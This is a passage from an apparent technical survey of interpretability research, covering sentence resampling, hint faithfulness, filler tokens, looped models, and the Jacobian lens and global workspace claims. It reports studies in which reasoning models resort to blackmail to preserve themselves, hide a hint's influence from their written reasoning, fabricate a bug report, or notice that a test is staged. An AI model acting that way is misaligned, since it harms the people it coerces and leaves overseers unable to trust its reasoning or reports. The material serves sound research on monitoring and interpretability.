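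These figures are upper limits on what an architecture can do between tokens, not measurements of what a trained model does. They also depend heavily on what counts as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that revises a block of text over many rounds. The model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if what passes between rounds is uninterpretable, but only 1.1 times if it is interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues want a figure that developers can calculate before training. They therefore count written reasoning as interpretable even if later training makes it garbled, so a model with a low opaque depth may still produce unreadable reasoning.

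### Dictionaries for whole sentences

In the card example, an SAE at layer 4 could have a unit for every card and reconstruct every vector perfectly. It would show cards 8, 20, 9 and 2 in four separate passes but have no unit for following the chain. A sentence like "Let me convert this to decimal first" poses the same problem on a larger scale, because it can determine what the model does for the next thousand tokens. Finding its effect on the answer requires running the model through those thousand tokens many times, because each run can turn out differently.

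Some researchers have trained dictionaries on units larger than single tokens. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) argues that token-level attributes can't explain reasoning behaviours, because the same token plays different roles in different contexts. Its SAE uses one vector per reasoning step, taken from the delimiter between steps. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) averages the activations within each sentence and trains SAEs on 430,122 sentences. The SAE in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) has to reproduce the text of a step given the preceding steps, so its code needs to hold only what the new step adds.

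Per-layer features can show that a sentence in the generated text makes a plan or checks a result, but determining whether the answer would have been different without that sentence requires an experiment on the text.

### Resampling a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs. They chose ten difficult maths problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

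For each sentence, they let the model finish the solution 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. In the second set, they kept only the runs in which the model replaced the sentence with one that meant something different. The sentence's importance is

D_KL[ p(answer | different sentence) ‖ p(answer | original sentence) ].

Suppose 80% of runs with the sentence end in "19" and 20% in "20", compared with 30% and 70% of runs without it. The importance is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58. If the model nearly always writes an equivalent sentence in its place, few runs without it remain and the estimate becomes unreliable.

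Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt had more influence than those that recalled facts or contained calculations. An older method, in which the model is stopped after each sentence and made to answer, ranks calculations highest. The rankings differ because a calculation often follows almost automatically once the plan is set.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20, but the first 6 needs only three bits, so the right answer is 19. The model's chances of success fell steadily until sentence 13, where it wrote that it would convert the number to decimal, and then rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point would not have revealed the sentence's importance, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

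After a sentence is removed, the model may make the same point later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text. The paper applied this method to a fictional scenario in which four reasoning models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Removing the ideas in sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which seem to explain the decision, took about one to four attempts and hardly changed the outcome (a KL divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

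Experiments with handwritten edits may underestimate how much a model relies on the text it generates. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, the models' decisions changed little on average. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced in that context had much larger effects.

### Heads that attend to particular sentences

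Bogdan and colleagues also looked for a mechanism by which important sentences could have their influence. For each attention head, they averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences and measured how much attention each sentence received from those at least four sentences later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated their attention on a few sentences. Heads' scores for this concentration were fairly consistent across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between one half of the problems and the other. The 16 most selective heads also tended to attend to the same sentences (r = 0.60, compared with 0.45 for random heads), especially plans, expressions of doubt and checks.

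*Thought Anchors* calls these "broadcasting" sentences, but as with Lorsa's broadcasting heads, the term means only that the information is available at many positions. In the resampling experiments, a sentence's receiver-head score correlated only modestly (0.22) with its causal effect on later sentences, and the scores partly reflect where in the solution a sentence occurs.

Removing receiver heads gave a similar result. The intact model solved 64.1% of attempts on a set of 32 problems. Removing 256 of its 1,920 heads lowered this to 48.8% when they were receiver heads and 52.7% when they were random heads from the same layers. With 512 heads removed, the figures were 27.7% and 37.3%, a statistically significant difference. Receiver heads seem to matter more than the average head, but the evidence comes from removing over a quarter of the model's heads.

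In a third experiment, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions in each later sentence changed. This isolates direct effects better than resampling does, though the model was not trained with attention blocked in this way. In the binary-digits problem, the experiment linked the decision to recheck "20" to the later discovery that the two answers disagreed, and linked both to the explanation that leading zeros don't count. This pattern of proposal, conflict and resolution spans more than fifty sentences, and no single vector contains it.

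### How far the text explains the answer

A sentence can influence an answer without giving the real reason for it. In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises 2025 results from Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which the rate at which reasoning models mentioned hints they had used was often below 20%, but much higher in some settings. An earlier test reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though it used only one type of hint.

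How often written reasoning is faithful therefore varies. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the text tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. It also cites work showing that models can continue "reasoning" long after they have settled on an answer.

Generated text can carry the influence of a hint it never mentions. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they selected a solution that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then gave the model the question without the hint and the first few sentences of that solution, and let it continue 100 times.

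The model chose the hinted answer more often as they included more of the solution, and the increase was usually gradual. No single sentence stood out as the source of the error. Across all solutions, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, so part of the influence may come from doubts that it didn't raise, which a reader can detect only by comparing many solutions.

### Computation over meaningless tokens

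Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, can test whether extra token positions help a model even when it writes no intermediate results. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues found that replacing written reasoning with dots didn't help the commercial models of the time. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use filler on 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers with a given sum. They needed it only for longer inputs. Ryan Greenblatt found that by 2025 some frontier models benefited from filler without special training. For example, adding 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions with three linked facts.

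Brauer and colleagues studied what happens at these positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% in DeepSeek and from 18% to 36% in Kimi. Dots, numbers and letters all helped, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help.

The logit lens applies a model's final unembedding to a vector from an earlier layer. When DeepSeek had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the lens showed the first number at the early filler dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in late layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, the lens usually showed both numbers but not their sum.

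To check whether the model used this information, they paired questions that required adding the same number to different facts, and copied the cache entries at 100 dots from the first question into the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The model therefore uses what is stored at the dots but also relies on other positions.

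The results fit the limit on serial depth. In the equations task, the intermediate values appeared at the dots in the same layer order as in a single pass without filler, but spread over more positions. When DeepSeek wrote its reasoning out, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots seem to provide room for more parallel work, like the repeated lists of cards, without returning any result to the first layer.

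Activations are also much more informative than the text when the text is filler. Brauer and colleagues used another language model to interpret the logit-lens readings and recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases. An SAE could probably find many of these values too, since individual positions hold them. But the intermediate values in these tasks were all easy to name, and the logit-lens method can't detect computation that exists only in attention patterns.

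### Models that loop internally

Some newer models feed the output of later layers back into earlier ones without generating a token. Ouro (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) runs its whole stack of layers several times for each token; the 2.6-billion-parameter version runs its 48 layers four times. Huginn repeats a core of four layers a variable number of times. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that increasing Huginn's repeats from 8 to 16 raised its accuracy on school maths problems from 26.7% to 38.2%, and that increasing them to 64 added only another 1.5 points. Coconut feeds the final hidden state back in as the next input instead of a token.

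In all three designs, opaque depth grows with the number of loops or hidden steps, though it need not become very large. In September, Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses internal loops. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, in a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*

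Dictionaries seem to be largely untested on latent reasoning models. The analyses of Ouro and Huginn listed in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) use tools such as the logit lens and scores for the answer after each loop. *Beyond Dense States* (2026) builds sparse transcoders into the reasoning model itself, which makes its hidden steps sparse by design but doesn't test whether a dictionary can explain an existing model. It is also unclear how much a dictionary could find in Coconut's hidden steps. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that hidden steps can encode intermediate results in maths problems, while *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) concludes that Coconut's hidden steps mostly act as placeholders.

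The two looped models may also need different dictionaries. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, gave Ouro a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". They found "Italy" in both the second and third loops, but a linear map from one loop to the next didn't carry the concept across. They suggest that Ouro turns its results into a token-like form at the end of each loop and then encodes them again. A dictionary trained on one loop might therefore work poorly on the next. In Huginn, the maps from activations to later states were almost identical across repeats, so one dictionary might work for all of them. But it would still describe each repeat separately, so a calculation that took ten repeats would appear as ten lists of features.

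## Evidence for a broadcast format inside language models

Wang and Reid found "Italy" inside Ouro with the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens looks for activations that make a model more likely to output a particular word, now or later in the text. In Claude models, these activations make up a small part of each vector, but changing them can redirect reasoning that never appears in the output. The paper also claims that unusually many of the model's components read and write these activations, which would make them a broadcast format.

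### How the Jacobian lens works

Suppose we add a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer l and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries some of it to later positions. At position t or any later position t′, the final-layer vector changes by roughly

Δh_final(t′) ≈ [∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)] δ.

The matrix in brackets is a Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final vector changes with coordinate j of the earlier one.

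One such matrix describes one pair of positions in one text, so it mixes what a direction generally does with what it happens to do in that text. The lens therefore uses an average:

J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t) over many texts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

Anthropic used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, similar to the text that models see in pretraining. The lens replaces all the layers above l with the single matrix J_l and then applies the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix W_U:

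lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_l h ) )

The result ranks every token in the vocabulary for one activation vector.

Suppose that strengthening a certain direction at layer 20 raises the score of "France" by 0.5 in 200 of the 1,000 texts, because those texts later mention the country. In ten texts that contain a question about a capital, it raises the score of "Paris" by 2. Averaged over all 1,000 texts, the effects are 0.1 for "France" and 0.02 for "Paris", so the lens labels the direction "France", even though its largest single effects are on "Paris".

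The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens (J-lens) in which J_l is the identity matrix, so it assumes that every layer uses the last layer's format. The tuned lens drops this assumption, but it is trained to predict the model's output and tends to skip intermediate steps. On a prompt that leads to "red" by way of "Mars", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards (the paper numbers every model's layers from 0 to 100). The J-lens recovered known intermediate steps better than the logit lens or the tuned lens, even when the Jacobians were averaged over only ten texts. Freezing the attention patterns while computing the Jacobians made little difference.

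Like an SAE, the J-lens reads one vector at one layer and one position, but its directions depend on the layers above. If an engineer edited those layers so that fewer components responded to "France", the J-lens vector for "France" would generally change, while an SAE's directions would not. The J-lens still can't show how many components read a direction, because one strong route to the output can have the same average effect as many weak ones. Showing broadcast therefore requires separate tests.

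### The J-space

Each row of W_U J_l is a J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so almost any activation can be written as a sum of enough J-lens vectors. The J-space contains only the activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors (usually up to 25 in the paper), with non-negative weights.

In three dimensions, if only one vector were allowed, the J-space would be a set of rays from the origin. Allowing two would add the flat wedges between pairs of rays, but most points would still lie outside the J-space. To split an activation, an algorithm searches for the few J-lens vectors whose sum best approximates it. That sum is the J-space part, and the remainder is the non-J-space part.

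In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a typical activation contained about 25 J-lens vectors, counted up to the point where adding another helped no more than adding a random direction. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* notes that this isn't the same as 10% of the dimensions or of the information. Delisle and Tan's finding that one direction can dominate the variance is another reason not to assume that vectors explaining little of the variance play a small role.

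The 25 vectors also represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six of them appeared in the lens at any one comma, and only one or two at a single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read the first few, including animals it hadn't read yet. The model seems to represent the category through many of its members.

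Lens readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they simply predict the next token. The paper calls the layers in between, from about 38 to 92, the workspace layers. An experiment that didn't use the lens also found a change near layer 38. Researchers blended the embeddings of two countries and inserted the blend into ordinary sentences. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as they changed the proportions. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them.

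### Swapping a step the model never writes

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers then measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" J-lens vectors the activation contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest unchanged. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

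Across 50 prompts of this kind, swapping in a random replacement from the same category made the matching answer the most likely one in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "spider" vector might contain a little of the "8" vector, in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, researchers swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

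They also tested whether the rest of the activation could do the same job. For each intermediate concept, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracted the average over all concepts. Only 10% to 15% of the variance of the resulting vector lay in the J-space. They then swapped either part on 90 prompts:

| What was swapped | Trials in which the matching answer came first |
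|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged vectors | 61% |
| Non-J-space part | 28% |
| Non-J-space part, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

Changing the non-J-space part can cause later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, which explains most of the 28%. Blocking this removes most of the effect (last row).

In a similar experiment, researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Only 6% to 7% of the variance of general concept vectors lay in the J-space, but swapping that part put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Changing the non-J-space part by the same amount did so in 5% of trials, and in none when researchers held the J-space fixed.

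### One country, several questions

A broadcast format should let different processes use the same content. To test this, researchers wrote prompts that asked for the capital, language or continent of France, and replaced the "France" vector with the "China" vector in the same way in each prompt. The model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and twelve swaps per question. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number-word swaps in none. Swaps worked best when the original concept was strong in the J-space. The model may therefore process small numbers by another route, or the representations it uses to work with them may not match the vectors for the number words.

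Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that Claude must be using one shared representation, because if each question had its own copy, editing one copy would have changed only one answer. But the swap acted at every position and over a band of layers, so it could have changed several copies at once if they lay along the same direction. The result is good evidence that different processes read countries in a common format, but weaker evidence that they all read a single stored copy.

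### What enters the J-space, and when

Claude uses the counting heads described earlier to track the length of a line of text so that it can break the line in the right place. The J-space seems to play no part in this. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage of fixed-width text, no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the line break.

This changed when researchers asked how long the line was. In one passage, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the same replacement changed the answer from "46" to "65". When they asked only for the number's first letter, numbers appeared at even more positions, and the answer changed from "F" to "S". Results were similar across eleven passages. The model could already use the length to break lines, but it put the length into the J-space only when a question required it.

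Content can also be in the J-space without affecting how the model performs a task. While Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens regardless of the task. When researchers swapped it for "French", the model gave a different answer about the passage's language, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it.

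Instructions can change the J-space without changing the rest of the activation. When researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, the lens score for "python" rose, but the output of a probe for real Python code, with its J-space part removed, barely changed. In another experiment, the model worked out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" and then, at higher layers, "seven", though the copied text showed no sign of the calculation.

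A concept can also have different roles at different layers. The model was given a sentence that implied France and had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector at layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it at layers 38 to 54 had almost no effect when the model had to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it had to name a different country.

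### Removing the J-space

To find out what the model can do without the J-space, researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't simply block the answer. When the ablation covered the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step factual questions fell close to zero.

The researchers ran fourteen tasks. Even heavy ablation hardly affected performance on multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment classification, judgments of grammatical acceptability, finding the odd one out, or extracting an answer from a passage. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets, decoding a Caesar cipher and trivia questions fell well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5.

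The paper interprets this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. But the tasks also differ in a simpler way. Those that held up under the ablation have answers that are in the prompt or belong to a short list of options, while those that suffered require the model to produce the answer. Trivia questions fit the paper's interpretation especially poorly, because Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. Some of the damage may come from removing words the model would need a few tokens later, since the ablation spares only candidates for the next token.

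Results on school maths problems support the paper's interpretation. The model held up much better when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, even though the working required more text. Written intermediate results can replace ones the model would otherwise have to hold internally, much as written-out cards let the six-layer model in the previous section follow a longer chain.

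A training experiment also tested the link between speech and silent reasoning. Researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. They then tested it without interruption in situations where an agent had made up a software bug and had to report on its work. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the J-lens vectors of 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. The same removal left the original model at 0.25. On a second test, about deceptive instructions in role-play, removing such vectors reversed only part of the improvement.

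### Broadcast across layers

The experiments so far concern behaviour. To find out whether the weights are set up for broadcast, researchers measured how strongly each MLP responds to different directions. For a unit vector v at layer l, they defined the gain as

gain(v) = ‖MLP_{l+1}(v)‖ / median of ‖MLP_{l+1}(r)‖ over random unit vectors r.

A random direction therefore has a gain of about 1. J-lens vectors also had a gain near 1 in the early layers, but their gain rose to about 10 in the workspace layers and fell again near the output. The gain stayed near 1 in every layer for the directions that single neurons in the preceding MLP write to.

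A few very sensitive neurons would be enough to produce high gain. To test whether many neurons respond, researchers compared each neuron's weights with a pool of directions, half of them J-lens vectors and half taken from neurons in adjacent layers. The closest match was a J-lens vector for about 15% of neurons before the workspace layers and 60% to 65% within them, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic also reports that, in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read or write J-space patterns as ordinary patterns.

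The gain test feeds the MLP one direction on its own. In real text, the MLP's response to a direction depends on the rest of the vector, so these figures reflect the model's weights more than its behavior on any particular input.

### Broadcast across tokens

Only attention can carry J-space content to later tokens. To find heads that specialise in this, researchers scored every head in the workspace layers on two measures. The first is how strongly the head's OV circuit transmits J-lens vectors compared with random directions. The second, label preservation, is how well each vector keeps its identity. For example, the output for the "lightning" vector should resemble "lightning" more than any other word. A head scores 1 for a vector if its output matches that vector best, 1/4 if that vector is only the fourth-best match, and so on. The researchers then subtracted the head's score for random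 directions so that heads gain no advantage from copying everything.

Researchers ranked the heads on strength and on preservation and kept the worse rank, so a head that came 3rd on one and 40th on the other counted as 40th. They called the top 1% "broadcast heads". The name implies a more general role here than it did for Lorsa's broadcasting heads, which each relayed one topic, because these scores average over many different words.

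They repeated the selection for other sets of directions, including SAE features, neuron outputs, and randomly rotated J-lens vectors, which kept their original lengths and the angles between them. The best heads for the original J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than the best heads for any of these sets.

Switching off the broadcast heads removed a good deal of J-space content. At the most affected layers, 67% of the 25 highest-ranked words in the lens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when researchers switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the randomly chosen heads.

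The effect was much larger on a test in which researchers added a word's J-lens vector throughout a user's message, told the model that a thought might have been implanted, and asked what it was. Switching off the broadcast heads reduced the rate of correct answers from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off random heads didn't lower it. Because the vector is at earlier tokens than the answer, this is good evidence that the heads relay J-space content that the model then uses.

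Anthropic also published responses from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one response, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors who study consciousness in AI systems call the evidence on broadcast heads inconclusive. They argue that the scores are averages, so each head might relay only part of the J-space, or relay it with limited accuracy.

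Another test came out of discussions between Anthropic and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. It uses sequences in which the first word determines the last (for example, "violin" is always followed eventually by "river"), with a varying number of unrelated words between them. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent.

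### Comparison with SAE features

SAEs and the J-lens work on the same vectors, so researchers could check how many SAE features lie close to the J-space. They applied the lens to each feature's direction and used a statistic called kurtosis to measure how sharply the scores peaked on a few words. They excluded features that simply predict the next token, because these also have sharp peaks. At most about 15% of the features at any layer passed the kurtosis threshold.

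One of the most sharply peaked features responds to limits and ranges, and the lens lists "limit" in several forms and languages. The lens gives unrelated words for features among the least sharply peaked, such as those for the first digit of a page range in a citation or the loop variable in code.

When researchers sorted SAE features by kurtosis, the most peaked ones had the highest MLP gain, while the bottom half had gain close to that of random directions. In the early workspace layers, the top 1% had even higher gain than the J-lens vectors. The researchers suggest that these features may be closer to the directions the model uses, since each J-lens vector has to stand for a single token. An ordinary per-layer dictionary can therefore contain much of what the J-lens finds, but it doesn't distinguish those features from the rest.

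The lens can also correct a feature's label. One SAE feature responded most strongly to technical prose about subjects such as neutron capture and the Hubble constant, which suggests a label like "scientific writing". The lens gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and some of the texts turned out to be hoaxes and April Fools' papers. The feature was also active in a staged test that tempts the model to blackmail someone. The model pointed out that the situation was a test in 28 of 50 runs, but in only 10 of 50 when the feature was suppressed.

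### How much the method guarantees

The J-lens is built from effects on the output, so it ought to find directions with large effects. Butlin and his co-authors make this point about broadcast in particular, and a simple example supports them. A token with unembedding vector u has the J-lens vector J_lᵀu. If the residual stream has two dimensions, and later layers amplify the first coordinate tenfold and leave the second unchanged, J_l is diagonal with entries 10 and 1. A token with u = (1, 1) then has the J-lens vector (10, 1), which points almost entirely along the first coordinate even though u weights both equally.

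The MLPs and heads in the broadcast tests are among the components that determine J_l, so J-lens vectors should have higher gain than random directions even without a broadcast format. Comparing them with rotated vectors doesn't rule out this explanation, because rotation also turns the vectors away from the amplified directions. Sorting SAE features helps a little, since SAE training doesn't use the model's output, but the sorting itself uses J_l. A stricter control would use the vectors J_lᵀr, where r is random. These favour amplified directions in the same way but don't correspond to any word.

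The behavioural tests are harder to explain this way. In "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the intermediate results are 21 and 42. When researchers replaced 42 with 63, the probability of 70 rose sharply, because 63 + 7 = 70. When they replaced 21 with 63, the probability of 133 rose instead, because 63 × 2 + 7 = 133. Later steps used the new number as an input, and the result depended on which step received it. A vector that merely pushed the model to say "63" would have favoured 63 both times.

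The Spanish passage also counts against the objection, because the same swap changed the author but not the language the model wrote in. Influence on the output isn't enough to explain these results either. The logit lens and the tuned lens are also tied to the output, but on two-step questions, removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding vector from either of them.

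The arithmetic example also suggests that much of the computation happens outside the J-space. Replacing the original 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition elsewhere and put only the result into the J-space. When researchers built an attribution graph with J-lens vectors as its nodes, most of the influence on the answer came through parts of the activations those vectors didn't cover.

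### Replications, and why the lens works

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports in his commentary that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, though one result was less clear. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept in the workspace layers worked much better than swapping the answer, but on some of the Qwen prompts both swaps worked about equally well. It is therefore possible that on those prompts "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for French things, and that the model doesn't go through a separate step.

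Nanda considers the evidence overwhelming that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results. He is less sure about the details of its structure, including some of the broadcast results, and suspects that some of these details may not hold in other models.

The basic readings are much easier to reproduce. *J-Space* applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" ranked first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This reproduces the lens's readings but doesn't test whether the model uses what the lens reads. Anthropic has released its code, and Neuronpedia hosts a version for open models.

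Nanda explains the lens with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the text doesn't yet show which fact will be needed, so the model looks up several, including basketball and Chicago. Many circuits might use "basketball" later, and many other names could lead to it, so representing the concept with the same direction each time is efficient.

That doesn't explain why the direction should be related to the word "basketball". Nanda's best guess is that, in some contexts, later layers move the concept to the right place and output it. He also suggests that training could favour this direction because the circuits that write and read the concept need to use the same one. Each training example may push them in a somewhat arbitrary direction, but if the pushes tend to lean slightly towards the output word, that shared part adds up while the rest cancels out.

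The same example helps explain why the J-lens works better than the alternatives. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word after "Jordan" but a likely one later, and the J-lens takes later words into account. Versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens at recovering intermediate steps. The tuned lens has a different problem, because it learns what usually follows when a model represents basketball, including ideas that the model computes only in later layers. The J-lens avoids this because a Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that later processing.

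On this account, a concept has a shared direction because many circuits use that concept. Nanda notes that if only one circuit ever reads "basketball" from a particular source, the source and the circuit may communicate in a direction of their own.

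## Whether a workspace could lie outside what these methods read

The J-lens reads the residual stream at one position, so it could only have found a workspace there. A transformer also keeps information in the key-value cache and in the text it writes, and a workspace could in principle exist in either. Nearly every component reads the residual stream, so we need a stricter test for a workspace than whether many components read it.

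### Four conditions and three candidate sites

In an outside commentary that Anthropic published, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long characterise global workspace theory by four conditions. The system must have specialised modules that work in parallel. A workspace of limited capacity must connect them, which creates a bottleneck. The workspace's contents must reach all the modules (global broadcast). What enters next must depend on what the workspace already holds (state-dependent selection), so that the workspace can guide the modules through a multi-step task. In the earlier example, the smell of smoke would push out other thoughts and make the person look for an exit.

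These conditions concern only how information moves. The commentators disagree about whether a system that met them would also feel anything.

| Condition | Residual stream at one position | Attention and the cache | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | heads and MLPs, but no known self-contained modules | the same | one network, or separate components in an agent |
| Bottleneck | none by design, though the J-space holds few ideas at once | none in storage | at most about 17 bits per token |
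| Global broadcast | higher layers at the same token | higher layers at later tokens | all layers at later tokens |
| State-dependent selection | some evidence | each head's query selects what it fetches | each new token depends on the text so far |

The condition about modules is the hardest to apply. Anthropic doesn't claim to have found self-contained modules in Claude, and Butlin and his co-authors suggest that a language model may consist of many circuits of very different sizes. If so, it is unclear what broadcasting to "all" of them would mean. According to the theory, a computation in the brain that doesn't use the workspace directly still belongs to a module that does. But whether the brain is modular is also disputed, so the lack of modules is a weak reason to rule out a workspace, and the other three conditions are more informative.

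### The residual stream at one position

In their 2023 survey *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues considered whether the residual stream could be a workspace. It is an obvious candidate because heads and MLPs communicate by reading from it and writing to it. But the survey found the case weak. The stream is as wide as the vectors these components take in, so the architecture creates no clear bottleneck, and higher layers can't send anything back to lower ones.

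The 2026 results weaken the objection about the bottleneck. The stream can hold a great deal, but the J-lens showed only one or two words from an unrelated list at any one layer. The contents also seem to compete. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model read a list of animals and then colours, and the animals had largely disappeared from the lens after the first colour. Words from a single category could otherwise stay for a long time, so the colours must have displaced the animals. The model could think about two concepts at once, but it had difficulty solving a multi-step arithmetic problem while holding another concept in the J-space.

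Some evidence also supports state-dependent selection. When researchers replaced an intermediate result in the arithmetic experiment described earlier, the next step used the new number, so the current contents at least influence what comes next.

The objection about direction still applies. If layer 20 writes "France" at the "Lyon" token, later layers can read it there, but layers 1 to 19 have already run.

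### Ignition and missing recurrence

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) look for another sign of a workspace, which they call ignition. They write that in the brain, the activity caused by a stimulus either dies away quickly or, after about a quarter of a second, suddenly amplifies itself and spreads. A stimulus exactly at the threshold can produce either result, varying from trial to trial.

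Their first draft noted that Anthropic had not shown anything similar. Anthropic then added the experiment with blended country embeddings described earlier, which used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. With the most ambiguous blends, activations from the middle layers onwards favoured one country in some sentences and the other in the rest. This split was especially clear in the J-space.

Dehaene and Naccache still consider ignition only partly demonstrated. They suggest showing a multimodal model an image at gradually increasing contrast. If the J-space ignites, its contents should switch on abruptly, while activity in earlier layers should rise steadily. But a network without a workspace might also commit abruptly to one interpretation, because later layers work better with a clear input. *Verbalizable Representations* cites earlier work that found similarly sharp boundaries in middle-layer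 representations.

A larger difference is that a standard transformer has no loops within a pass, whereas loops between brain regions keep the contents of the human workspace active. Dehaene and Naccache give two factors that may reduce this difference. First, successive layers perform successive steps, so depth could serve the role that time has in the brain. Second, the model takes its own output as input, which links its current J-space contents to later ones.

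Depth can partly substitute for recurrence. A recurrent network that applies the same operation five times can be unrolled into five layers with identical weights, so a 40-layer model can imitate up to 40 such steps. But a result from layer 20 can return to layer 1 only through generated text, so to apply a layer 5 circuit to that result in the same forward pass, the model needs a second copy of the circuit after layer 20.

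### How large the blind spot was

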